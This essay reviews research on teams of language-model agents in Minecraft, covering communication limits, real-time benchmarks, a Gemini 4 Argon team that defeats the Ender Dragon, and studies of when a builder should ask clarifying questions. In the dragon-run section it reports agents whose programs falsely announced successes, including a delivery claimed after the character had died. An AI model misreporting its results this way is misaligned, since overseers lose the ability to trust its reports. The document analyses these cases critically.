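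The trained model learned from runs in which Llama 3.3 70B had done well, on recipes and blueprints that were not in the test. It then beat that much larger model at crafting. Some of the untrained model's trouble therefore probably came from unfamiliarity with the tools and the task, which a modest number of examples could fix.

As teams grew from two agents to five, their success rate in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% to less than 30%, although no agent had more to do. Larger teams may have had more dishes to make, and so more chances to fail, but that would explain little of the fall. A team that completes two dishes 90% of the time succeeds with each one about 95% of the time. At that rate, a team would complete five dishes 77% of the time.

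The agents also got in each other's way. In one construction task, an agent laid a layer of stone and the others destroyed it. In a crafting task, one agent gave another some gold nuggets to make a golden carrot, and the second agent thanked it and gave three of the nuggets back.

### Testing whether communication is the bottleneck

White and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is efficient communication in natural language, citing a performance drop of over 15% when agents have to explain a detailed plan to each other. Elsewhere the same paper says "as much as 15%", and a later version, *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, says "up to" 15%. The results for cooking are less regular than any of these phrases suggests. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, by how many of the two agents could not see the recipes.

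| Model | Neither blocked | One blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92 | 75 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 58 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the tasks | 42 | 17 | 0 |

The first two columns cover 12 tasks each and the last only 6, so GPT-4o's apparent improvement means five successes out of six. Across all four models combined, success falls from 60% with neither agent blocked to 46% with both blocked, close to the reported loss. Without the small trained model, it falls only from 67% to 61%. In crafting, the four models together went from 50% with the full plan to 45% with a partial one. With so few tasks, chance could explain most of these differences.

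Hiding a recipe also may not make agents talk. The test dishes include bread, cake and baked potatoes, and GPT-4o may have done well with both agents blocked because it already knew the recipes. If so, the experiment underestimates how much trouble an agent would have with a plan that only its partner knew.

The standard mindcraft prompt could have the opposite effect, because it tells agents to be brief and adds "don't give instructions or make lists unless asked". An agent that has to teach its partner a seven-step recipe needs to give instructions or make a list. The prompt's wording affected the scores in MineCEraft.

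Some failures that look like poor communication are partly caused by the agents' tools. In one crafting task, two agents needed three books for a bookshelf. One had two books and the other had one, so they only had to pool them. But the planning tool counts only the inventory of the agent that calls it, so it reported that ingredients for another book were missing. The agents set off to gather materials instead of sharing. A more careful agent would have noticed the spare book despite the tool's misleading report.

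In one task, two agents, Andy and Jill, had to make a campfire. Andy could see the plan and Jill had the coal. Andy remarked that they could now make the campfire, but never asked Jill for the coal. Jill couldn't see the plan and thought they needed charcoal, so she went off to make some. One sentence from Andy would have prevented this. Removing communication reduced Llama 3.3 70B's success in crafting from 36% to 0%, so these tasks require some exchange of information.

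The rule that limits each conversation to two agents complicates the evidence from larger teams. The rule doesn't affect a team of two, but in a team of five, at most two pairs can talk at any moment, which leaves one agent out. An agent with news for the whole team has to start four conversations, and the news may be out of date by the fourth.

In one failed cooking task, Andy needed sugar cane for a cake, and Bob had already collected some. Andy asked Jill for it, and Jill replied that Andy had it. Andy then searched for more and found none, and the team scored 0. In a group chat, Bob would have seen the question and could have answered it. The models also made mistakes, since Andy could have asked Bob next. But some of the drop in performance from two agents to five may come from the chat system rather than from how well the models use language. Running the same tasks with a group chat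 would show how much.

### Less talk and more training

No MineCollab scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. Evidence about how newer models work in teams comes from other sources, including the Gemini 4 agents that coordinated by chat and beat the game. The closest thing to a rerun of MineCollab is *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which kept GPT-4o as the model and changed the rules for communication between agents.

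They made 200 construction episodes for teams of two or three, with materials split between the agents. In ordinary mindcraft, an agent that runs into a problem tends to tell its partners at once. Jian and colleagues added a program that first estimates how important the problem is, how easily the agent could solve it alone and how much a partner could help. The program opens the chat only if the case for help is strong enough, and passes borderline cases to a language model. For example, an agent short of planks makes some without telling anyone. If it needs a part it cannot make, it sends a request in a fixed format.

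The average number of messages fell from 78 to 11, while the share of the blueprint completed rose from 21.5% to 32.8%. In the original system, agents had often asked for help with problems they could have solved themselves. These results fit the view that communication was inefficient, but they are evidence against letting agents talk more. However, the new system also included a routine that finds a way to craft, smelt or collect missing materials. Some of the improvement may come from this routine, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of fewer messages.

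Another approach is to train agents together, as Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) did on two small Minecraft tasks in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*. In the first task, two agents gather wood, stone and iron on a map of at most ten by ten cells. One agent can harvest only wood and the other only stone and iron, and each sees only a small area, so an agent may find something that only its partner can harvest. In the second task, the agents build a bridge from opposite ends, and some of the pillars that might support it are dangerous. The agents have four turns for each task.

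Two methods of prompting an untrained model to act as a team scored 0% on both the gathering and bridge tasks. Training the agents together on a shared reward raised success to 78% for gathering and 81% for the bridge. Chen and colleagues then added a component that learns to estimate the task's hidden state and predict the partner's next action, which raised success to 93% and 94%. A single trained agent scored 70% on gathering and 30% on the bridge, so teamwork helped more with the bridge.

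Training can evidently teach agents to coordinate when prompts did not. But the untrained model also scored 0% when working alone, so the team's failure may have had little to do with communication. The test set also had only seven maps for gathering and three for the bridge.

### New scenes and larger teams

MineCollab tests agents on new recipes and blueprints. *TeamCraft* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024) also tests new surroundings and a team size absent from training. It has 55,000 variations of building, clearing, farming and smelting tasks. Each agent sees an image from its own position, and images from above, the left and the front show the team what to build or clear. The agents use eight ready-made skills that run through Mineflayer.

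The group trained models on demonstrations by teams of two or three agents. The models did about as well in new scenes as in familiar ones, but worse with new goals or four agents. One model that had not been trained on beetroot as a crop tried to sow beef when asked to farm beetroot. With four agents, a model often gave work only to the first three. This could make a building task impossible, because each agent carried blocks that the others lacked.

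In many of these tests, a single model received every agent's view and chose all their actions, so the agents didn't have to communicate. Adding an agent can therefore hurt performance even without conversation, which is another reason not to attribute MineCollab's whole drop in performance to language. The comparison is imperfect because TeamCraft's model was trained on teams within a fixed range of sizes, while most of the models in MineCollab were not.

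Long and colleagues also let each agent choose its own actions, knowing only its own view and what the team had at the start. These agents could watch each other but not chat. When one model controlled all the agents, about 1% of actions conflicted because agents did the same thing at the same time. When each agent chose for itself, the rate was 13% in the ordinary test and 24% in teams of four. A short message such as "I'll plant this row" might have prevented many of these conflicts, but they did not test that.

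Jian and colleagues studied split materials in the building tasks of VillagerBench, another set of team tasks in Minecraft. They used VillagerAgent, whose central planner divides the job according to which steps depend on others. When they locked key materials in separate places and turned off the automatic sharing of each agent's status, the average building score fell from 36% to 22%. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from splitting the materials. Their rules for opening the chat brought the score back to 35%.

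### When one agent cannot finish

The agents in these tasks could often take their time, and a capable agent could sometimes do everything alone. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks that agents must do quickly and that no agent can do alone. Its benchmark, TickingCollabBench, appeared in June 2026 and has 634 tasks of three kinds.

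In the first kind of task, a flood of lava, water or loose snow spreads across the map. The agents must find out what is coming, gather suitable blocks and build a shelter high enough to protect the whole team. Wood doesn't work against lava because it burns. In the second, the agents must mine a set number of blocks that appear and then vanish, typically after about half a minute. In the third, they fight a powerful monster that keeps summoning helpers. Agents differ in traits such as speed, tools, health and how far they can see.

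The group defined four measures of how hard a task is as a test of collaboration.

**Heterogeneity** measures how different the agents are. For each pair of agents, it takes the difference in every attribute, scales it to lie between 0 and 1, and averages the results. It then averages over all pairs. For a numerical attribute, the scaled difference is the difference divided by the range the benchmark allows. For a set, such as the tools an agent carries, it is 1 minus the share of items that both agents have. If speeds can range from 2 to 6 blocks per second, two agents with speeds of 3 and 5 differ by 2/4, or 0.5. If they also have no tools in common, they differ by 1 in tools, and their heterogeneity over these two attributes is 0.75.

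**Necessity** compares the work with what the best single agent could do in the time available:

N = minₐ [ Σₖ (Wₖ / Rₐₖ) ] / T

Wₖ is the amount of work of type k, such as the number of stone blocks to mine, Rₐₖ is how fast agent a does that work, and T is the time limit. The formula calculates how long each agent would need to do all the work alone, takes the shortest of these times, and divides it by T. For example, if a team has to mine 60 blocks in 100 seconds and its best miner mines 0.5 blocks a second, that miner would need 60/0.5 = 120 seconds, so N = 120/100 = 1.2. One agent cannot finish in time, but two equally fast agents could do the mining in 60 seconds.

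A value of N above 1 shows that one agent will fail, but because the formula leaves out walking and planning, the agent can also fail when N is below 1. With 45 blocks, for example, N would be 0.9, but a miner who spent 15 seconds walking would miss the deadline. A value above 1 also doesn't prove that the agents have to talk, since two miners at opposite ends of a field could each dig 30 blocks without exchanging messages.

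**Dynamicity** is the number of changes in the world that the agents did not cause, divided by the length of the task. If 200 blocks appear or vanish this way during a 100-second task, dynamicity is 2 per second. The measure ignores how hard the changes are to predict. Lava advancing steadily in one direction can produce a high value, even though an agent that has seen it move twice can largely predict where it will go next.

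**Time-to-failure** is how long the team has before a failure it can't undo. Depending on the task, this is the time until the flood arrives, the shortest lifetime of a block or, in the fight, the team's total health divided by the damage its enemies do per second. A team with 160 points of health that loses 5 a second has 32 seconds.

The table compares the averages for TickingCollabBench with those that Yi and colleagues calculated for MineCollab.

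| Task | Heterogeneity | Necessity | Dynamicity | Time-to-failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCollab: cooking | 0.43 | 1.87 | 0 | unlimited |
| MineCollab: crafting | 0.44 | 1.76 | 0 | unlimited |
| MineCollab: construction | 0 | 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| Prepare for a crisis | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.79 | 44 seconds |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 0.72 | 1.42 | 2.98 | 33 seconds |
| Raid a boss | 0.31 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 25 seconds |

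By these figures, MineCollab's cooking and crafting tasks need a partner at least as much as the new ones do. The new tasks differ in that the world changes by itself and a slow decision can be fatal. "Unlimited" excludes MineCollab's overall time limits, which are several minutes long. The zeros for construction are odd, since White and colleagues describe giving each agent different materials, so I would not rely much on that row.

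### Running the clock

GPT-5.1 wrote the task descriptions, and a program removed those that looked impossible. For the floods, the program estimated how long the agents would need to gather blocks and build, allowing half a second for each block placed, and required at least twice the estimated time before the flood arrived. A team that decided instantly should therefore have had time to spare.

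Yi and colleagues tested two ways of organising a team. In the first, one model receives every agent's observations and plans for all of them. In the second, each agent plans for itself, proposes a division of work and waits for replies. These agents can message several partners at once, so MineCollab's limit of two does not apply. Each team played once with the world paused while a model generated a response, and once in real time.

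The table shows GPT-5.1's success rates as percentages. The scheduler is an ordinary program with hand-written rules. It has information on what kind of flood is coming and from where, or receives immediate notice when a block or monster appears.

| Task | One planner, paused | One planner, real time | Separate agents, paused | Separate agents, real time | All-knowing scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
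| Prepare for a crisis | 42 | 15 | 24 | 2 | 91 |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62 | 5 | 54 | 0 | 80 |
| Raid a boss | 28 | 6 | 40 | 3 | 59 |

The teams almost always failed in real time. A model call took about 20 seconds on average, long enough for an agent to place 40 blocks, so a team could make only one or two decisions in the 25 to 44 seconds before failure. DeepSeek-R1, the other model tested, did no better. With one planner, its success rate at mining fell from 65% with the world paused to 0% in real time.

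The paused teams also did worse than the scheduler, so delay was not the only problem. Part of this gap arose because the agents had to scout for information about the flood that the scheduler had from the start. The rest presumably comes from worse planning. Giving a language model the same information as the scheduler would separate the two effects. The best division of work is too hard to compute exactly, so a better program might beat the scheduler's 59% against the boss.

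A single planner did better than separate agents in five of the six paused comparisons across the two models, even though the separate agents could message the whole team. Letting agents talk to several partners therefore does not guarantee good teamwork. Messages and calls to the model increased rapidly with team size, and agents spent much of their time negotiating. Agents used no game time to think while the world was paused, but they still used it when waiting for a reply.

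Larger teams did better at mining and fighting, where an extra agent adds speed or damage. They tended to do worse in the floods, because every agent had to survive and a bigger team needed a bigger shelter. The effect of team size depends on the task, so MineCollab's steep fall does not establish a general rule about teams of language models.

### What a paused world hides

Many benchmarks pause the game while the model plans. This tests whether the model can make a good plan at all, but not whether the plan still makes sense by the time the agent carries it out. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes TeamCraft as turn-based because it pauses, and EviCraft stopped its clock while the model was generating.

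Response time can reverse the ranking of models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six simple games outside Minecraft, including Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions, took about half a second. When the games paused while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

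Pausing also hides how long coordination takes. A central planner can combine what every agent sees, but in real time the agents stand idle while it plans, and those that finish early wait for the others. Wang and colleagues ran teams of four in a shooting game and found that this delay could cancel the benefit of central control. All five models they tested did worse at the cooperative task in real time. In TickingCollabBench, central planning kept a small lead in real time with GPT-5.1, but both kinds of team did so badly that the lead has little practical value.

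The drop from paused to real-time scores reflects more than delay, however. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), pausing raised GPT-6 Luna's success from 20.4% to 31.4% on tasks that require an agent to understand a changing scene but not to act quickly. On tasks that do require quick action, the model succeeded only 29.8% of the time even when paused, so a faster version would still fail most of them.

A real-time score also depends on the computers that run the model. The 20-second delay in TickingCollabBench included whatever time the hosting service took, and the same model could do better on faster hardware. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a token clock, which advances the world by a fixed amount for each token, or piece of text, that the model generates. If 100 tokens count as one second, a 2,000-token response always advances the world by 20 seconds, whichever computer produces it. This makes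 comparisons fairer and still penalises long deliberation. But anyone choosing an agent for a real job would also need to know the actual delay, because an emergency such as a flood continues while the server is busy.

Researchers have tried to reduce the damage by separating slow thinking from fast action. Between games, Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without calling the slower model during play. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and Zheng, 2025) describes agents that plan and act at the same time, so a new plan can interrupt an action already under way.

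Minecraft's ready-made tools also let an agent spend 20 seconds deciding to mine 60 blocks and then work for two minutes on a single command. This is efficient as long as nothing changes, but the agent needs some way to stop if lava cuts off the route or a partner finishes the job first.

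## A 27-hour team run to the end of the game

Minecraft has no fixed goal, but it has a final boss, the Ender Dragon, and players generally count killing it as beating the game. In 2022, *MineDojo* listed killing the dragon among its most ambitious goals for agents. After DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds, Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, said in Scientific American that the dragon was an even bigger target. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The game kept running while the agents were thinking. About 81 in-game days passed, which at 20 minutes a day is almost the whole run.

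### What the agents had to work with

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* describes agents designed for general coding work, each with its own cloud machine, a file editor, version control and web search. To play, an agent wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it through Mineflayer and a route-planning add-on, and read the text that came back, such as its position, its inventory or an error message. A typical program ran for about half a minute. Each player had a program running only 40% of the time, and the average gap between programs was nearly a minute and a half.

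The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game. They had to defeat the dragon from a fresh start, within the rules of survival mode, and could share the work as they liked. They also received the more general instructions DeepMind uses in every environment, which were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write down lessons and report honestly. Nobody gave them roles, a strategy or ready-made helper programs. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the logs but never played.

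The agents communicated through the game's chat, which reached all four players, and through a shared memory for notes. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when an agent's record of the session grew too long, its software condensed it, and details that the agent had not saved could disappear. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. All four agents later wrote programs with a helper function that avoids the problem, 655 programs in total. More than half of all the programs use another helper, which stops leftover code from a program that has run out of time.

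The table shows when the team first completed the main steps. The Nether is a dimension full of lava and fire, and the End is where the dragon lives.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 h 06 min | Stone tools |
| 0 h 14 min | Iron tools and a bucket |
| 1 h 04 min | Flint and steel, for lighting the first portal |
| 1 h 42 min | Portal to the Nether |
| 2 h 57 min | Nether fortress |
| 3 h 06 min | Ender pearls |
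| 4 h 17 min | Blaze rods |
| 10 h 43 min | Eyes of Ender |
| 13 h 17 min | Stronghold and its portal to the End |
| 13 h 33 min | Arrival in the End |
| 26 h 34 min | Last of the ten crystals that heal the dragon |
| 27 h 14 min | Dragon defeated |

By then the agents had run 2,783 programs, sent 229 chat messages and died 605 times. They had called the model about 24,000 times, using 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens. Most of the input was text the system had already processed and could reuse cheaply. The total comes to about $520 at Gemini's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

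### Agreeing on roles

Ten minutes into the run, the agent janesick proposed a division of labour. Within another minute, auratian replied with a different plan, and gyldenia answered "Copy that!" The agents soon settled into separate jobs. Gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, while the fourth agent, bulicame, went underground for diamonds. Janesick smelted iron and made tools. Auratian prepared the portal and found the lava they needed in a village. Janesick placed the last block of the portal's frame, and auratian lit it two seconds later.

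Unlike the teams in MineCollab, these four agents all started with nothing and had the same abilities, so any of them could have done any job. The episode is good evidence that agents can agree on roles without instructions, but it doesn't show that the roles saved time. DeepMind would have to time one agent alone, or four agents without chat, to find that out.

The team also sent surprisingly few messages, one for every 12 programs. Shared notes and chests presumably replaced some of the messages that agents send in mindcraft. Some messages were false because the agents put chat announcements inside their programs. One of auratian's programs falsely announced a success, and auratian corrected it two minutes later, blaming an "unguarded script branch". One second after Janesick's character burned to death, it reported that it was bringing back twelve blaze powder. Gyldenia pointed out the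 contradiction within three minutes.

### Finding the stronghold

To reach the End, players need Eyes of Ender, which they craft from ender pearls and blaze powder. The pearls come from tall creatures called Endermen, which teleport towards anyone who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters with a ceiling two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and attacked from inside. Blaze powder was harder to bring back. Besides the fire that killed janesick, a fireball from a flying monster destroyed a pile of dropped items. More than six hours passed between the first blaze rod and the first Eye.

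A thrown Eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, the underground building that contains the portal to the End. One throw gives the direction but not the distance, so Janesick threw two from different places and worked out where their paths would cross. Its program read each Eye's position every 50 milliseconds, once per game update, and calculated a direction from the readings.

If throw 1 starts at horizontal coordinates (x₁, z₁) and flies in direction (u₁, w₁), every point on its line has the form (x₁ + t₁u₁, z₁ + t₁w₁), where t₁ is the distance flown. The second throw gives a similar line, and the two cross where both coordinates agree:

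x₁ + t₁u₁ = x₂ + t₂u₂

z₁ + t₁w₁ = z₂ + t₂w₂

Solving for the distance along the first line gives:

t₁ = [(x₂ − x₁)w₂ − (z₂ − z₁)u₂] / (u₁w₂ − u₂w₁)

One throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines from the throws crossed about 1,280 metres from that starting point, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), so the estimate was off by 43 metres. The line from this throw passed within 20 metres of the room, an error of less than one degree. Strongholds have many rooms, so the Eye may have been heading for a different room.

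This is school geometry, and janesick deserves credit mainly for seeing that it applied and writing code that worked. Outdoors, most of the difficulty would be in the measurements. If a surveyor takes bearings on a target 1,300 metres away from two points 200 metres apart, the lines cross at only about 9 degrees. A one-degree error in one bearing, which is easy to make with a hand compass, then moves the crossing by roughly 150 metres. Janesick's program received its own position and the Eye's as exact numbers. Human players have some of the same help, since Minecraft can display their coordinates and the direction they are facing.

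### Twelve Eyes in the water

The team then had to carry twelve Eyes to the stronghold. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all of them, eight metres from bulicame. A player who dies drops everything, and the dropped items vanish after five minutes. Janesick and auratian each told bulicame exactly where the Eyes were and when they would disappear, and bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

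The rescue took good teamwork, but the game made it much easier. An agent keeps running after its character dies, so auratian could report where its body had been, and a message with coordinates was enough to guide bulicame there. A diver looking for a bag in a dark river would need better directions than coordinates, and the person who dropped it might not be able to give any.

### Fourteen hours with the dragon

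The team spent half the run in the End, where the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents examined the dragon's internal state, including the number for its current phase of behaviour. They wrote rules for each other: never wait on the arrival platform, approach the dragon only when it has perched, and leave the End if the dragon gets stuck. The quickest way to leave was to jump into the void and die, since a dead player reappears at their bed in the ordinary world. At one point all four agents jumped within six minutes so that the server would unload the empty End and reset the dragon.

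These rules dealt with symptoms of the main problem, which was that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon to full health. auratian pointed this out only about 21 hours into the run. It also worked out how to reach the crystals, by stacking dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes. Bulicame, down to 2.5 of its 20 health points, then killed the dragon.

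Most guides to the fight explain that the crystals heal the dragon, so the model had almost certainly seen this in training. The team still spent more than seven hours in the End before acting on it. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model can explain a monster or an item well but then fail to use that knowledge in play. Writing down rules after each failure evidently helped the agents avoid repeating mistakes, but it did not quickly lead them to the cause of their failures.

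### What one run can show

The server recorded the victory and DeepMind kept every program and its output, so the win is not in doubt. It was also the first launch the researchers tried, so they did not pick it from a series of failures. But they don't know how often the same setup would succeed. If all n runs succeed, the lowest success rate p that fits the results at the 95% level is given by pⁿ = 0.05. That rate is 5% for one run and would be 76% for eleven. The ten extra runs would cost about $5,200 at the introductory price.

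The team played on Easy difficulty, which helped because monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger cannot kill a player. Difficulty can greatly affect how well models do. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) found that the best models win that card game more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and at most 20% of the time at the hardest.

Mineflayer also gave the agents access to blocks hidden behind rock, which EviCraft found helped greatly in the search for diamonds. This would have helped less with the stronghold, which was far outside the loaded part of the world until an agent walked there. In the End dimension, the agents received exact readings of the dragon's health and behaviour, which a person has to judge by watching it.

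Prior knowledge helped throughout, but we can't tell how much because this run didn't alter the game's rules as the recipe experiments did. The agents could also have searched the web. None of their programs did, and they mention no web source in their chat, but an agent could still have looked something up between programs.

About 610 programs, or 22%, ended in an error. Human programmers also run code that fails, and the agent can use the error message to fix its program. A program that finishes without an error but wrongly reports success can do more harm. The server also restarted six times from saves made every five minutes, and each restart could have undone a few minutes of progress or losses.

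The run is hard to compare with human play. The researchers cite a median of 45 hours for players to finish the main story, but four agents playing for 27 hours amount to 109 player-hours. The fastest human run on a random map took less than seven minutes.

### Two earlier dragon kills

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* cites two community projects that had also reported killing the dragon. AI Bengineering's project used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft, and it won on Normal difficulty in September 2026. Malde's project paired a planner with a model that selects actions. They played a fixed map chosen for speedruns, on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile monsters.

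DeepMind's researchers say that, to their knowledge, their run was the first to complete the game autonomously from start to finish. Because Claude had already won the game, that claim depends on their conditions, which were a random map, the standard Mineflayer library and no game-specific tools written by people for the run. These conditions matter because Gemini's agents had to write code for things that Claude may have been able to do with one command. But the route planner that all four used is also a Minecraft tool written by people, although it was already public. Claude's win also shows that the game does not require a team.

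We can't judge from the two wins which model is stronger. Claude had better tools but a harder setting and no teammates, and the software around a model can change its score a lot. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, rose from 30% to 100% when the model ran inside NVIDIA's own agent system.

### Cheap failure

Each player died about once every 11 minutes. A player that died lost the items it was carrying and the time it took to walk back, but the buildings and chests stayed where they were, and the agent kept its notes and code. The team could therefore learn to fight the dragon by losing to it dozens of times. A robot that fell off a roof would need repairs before its next attempt, and its operators would not let it fall on purpose to get home.

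Some losses in Minecraft are also serious. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours, according to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The agent gathered six blaze rods and three ender pearls and stored them in a chest beside its bed. An exploding monster called a creeper then destroyed the chest and the bed. The agent gave up its quest and farmed potatoes for hours, repeatedly reminding itself never to leave valuables in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper. The report likens this behavior to discouragement but says researchers have not settled on an explanation. By contrast, Gemini's team went back for more after losing its blaze powder. Teammates may have helped, but the model and the software were also different.

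Strong models can sometimes win even when death is final, as in NetHack, where a player whose character dies has to start a new game. Kenny reports that GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. However, its first two attempts used up only time and computing, so failing had little consequence beyond the game in which it happened.

Minecraft's Hardcore mode, in which a dead player cannot return, would be a natural setting for a second Gemini run. GameSpot's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* reports that the AI streamer Neuro-Sama killed the dragon in this mode on run 87, but that people repeatedly saved her character from death. The human streamers Kai Cenat and IShowSpeed died 42 times and took almost 106 hours to beat it, according to Sportskeeda's *Kai Cenat and IShowSpeed finally beat Hardcore Minecraft after 105 hours*.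 The 605 deaths on Easy do not predict how Gemini would do in Hardcore, since its agents had little reason to avoid death and sometimes chose it. They might play more carefully if they could not come back.

### From the dragon to software work

DeepMind's researchers argue that complex software and enterprise tasks require the same long-horizon coding and coordination as their run. The run does resemble that work, since the agents wrote and debugged code for more than a day, kept notes that remained when their records were condensed, and corrected each other's reports. Software developers can also test changes on a copy of a system, where many failures do little harm, so trial and error is more realistic in software than on a building site.

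But the agents were built for software work and then put into Minecraft. Their success is evidence that coding skills carry over to the game, whereas the researchers' claim needs evidence of transfer in the other direction. The game also had one fixed goal that the server could check. An enterprise project may have several managers who want different things, and an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may be unable to get it back.

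Running several models many times, both in Minecraft and on long software projects, would help test whether the game measures something relevant. If it does, the models that coordinate well in one should also coordinate well in the other, even among models with similar scores on short coding tasks. Without controlling for those scores, a correlation could simply mean that stronger models do better at both.

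Researchers could also remove the shared memory in both settings. If Minecraft teams took hours longer without it but software teams were barely affected, the two would be relying on different skills. A third experiment could give the software agents a few irreversible actions and count how often they check before taking one.

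## Human partners whose goals the agent must infer

The agents that killed the dragon started with a written goal. A person who wants help building a house also has a goal, but a helper sees only the part that the person's messages and building reveal. Researchers have used Minecraft to study how an agent can infer the rest of the goal by asking questions or by watching what the person does next.

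### Testing with people

Minecraft's popularity makes it easier to find participants for such studies. Many people already know how to play, and others can learn the controls quickly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) prepared participants with a written guide and one practice round.

An expert can also control the agent's character, and the participant doesn't have to know. Researchers can record the expert to learn what good help looks like, then compare their software with the expert. An assistant that knocks down a wall by mistake wastes only a few minutes.

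These advantages affect who takes part and what they ask for. To train their assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building, four of whom had played Minecraft before. Experienced players know what the game allows and rarely ask for anything else. They also risk nothing, so they have less reason to choose their words carefully than someone talking to a real builder. Researchers often set the goal themselves so that a program can check the result.

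### When a builder should ask

IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) was a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. It used the same roles as the Architect–Builder dialogues, but added the problem of deciding whether the Builder should act on an instruction or ask about it first.

The organisers collected most of their data from crowd workers, who built in a web browser. One worker spent a minute adding to or changing a partly built structure, then wrote an instruction for someone else to do the same. A second worker either followed the instruction or marked it as unclear and wrote a question. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions, or 13%, were marked as unclear.

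Most of the questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. One instruction called for four blocks to the east of the highest block, and the reader asked what colour they should be. Another was to destroy the three stacked red blocks on the east side, but the stack had four. A reader can notice the missing colour from the instruction alone, but has to look at the blocks to see that the count is wrong.

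People often disagree about whether an instruction is unclear. When three annotators judged 100 of the instructions again, their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale. The organisers also discarded instructions of fewer than five words. Players' commands to the Facebook bot were shorter than that on average, so this rule would have removed many of them. Short commands are probably the ones that most often need a clarifying question.

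Teams had to predict whether the second worker had asked a question. The score was macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for clear and unclear instructions. A program that called every instruction clear would be right 87% of the time but score only 0.47. The top three teams averaged 0.76. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model that read only the instruction scored 0.73, and adding a written description of the blocks raised this to 0.76. These models evidently relied mostly on the instruction's wording, so they may have missed many cases like the stack of four.

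In another task, teams had to rank a pool of human-written questions for each unclear instruction. A model got 1 point for ranking the right question first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on. The top three teams averaged 0.58, about what a model would get by ranking the right question first half the time and sixth the other half. Only one question counted as right for each instruction, so a model could lose points for favoring an equally sensible question about something else the instruction left unclear.

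In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) studied the same decision in the Architect–Builder dialogues. They sorted all 4,904 Builder messages into eight types. About 24% asked for missing information, and another 21% asked the Architect to check something, as in "Is this the cross you wanted?" At each point where a human Builder had acted or spoken, their model had to choose between building, asking for information and saying something else.

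The model chose to build at 94% of the points where the human did, but asked at only 64% of the points where the human asked for information. At 22% of those points it built instead. It also asked too often, since only about a third of its questions came where the human had asked for information. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the human's other actions include requests for a check, where a question might also have been reasonable.

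IGLU also tested agents that had to move around and place blocks, and the best scored an F1 of 0.25. In a human evaluation, each crowd worker did the same building task with two anonymous agents on a Minecraft server and chose the better one. The organisers recorded 45 of these comparisons.

| Agent | F1 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 |
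| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 |

Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement between people's preferences and the F1 scores, but the evidence is weak. Seventeen wins out of 30 could easily be chance, and workers preferred the baseline, which had a lower F1, to MHB-Pegasus in 9 of 15 comparisons. The workers' comments are clearer. No agent completed its task or met expectations, and workers complained that the agents were unresponsive and imprecise.

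Because IGLU scored asking and building separately, its results don't show whether a good question leads to a better structure. *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (2023) combined the two. People could give an IGLU agent four forms of help after a mistake, which improved its performance. The agent could also detect when it was confused and ask a question.

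### Sharing a goal without knowing it

An assistant can learn what somebody wants by asking or by watching. If a player lays a rectangle of stone on the grass, a good helper may guess that it is the outline of a house and start digging out the floor. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that infers goals this way by treating help as an assistance game, an idea from the mid-2010s.

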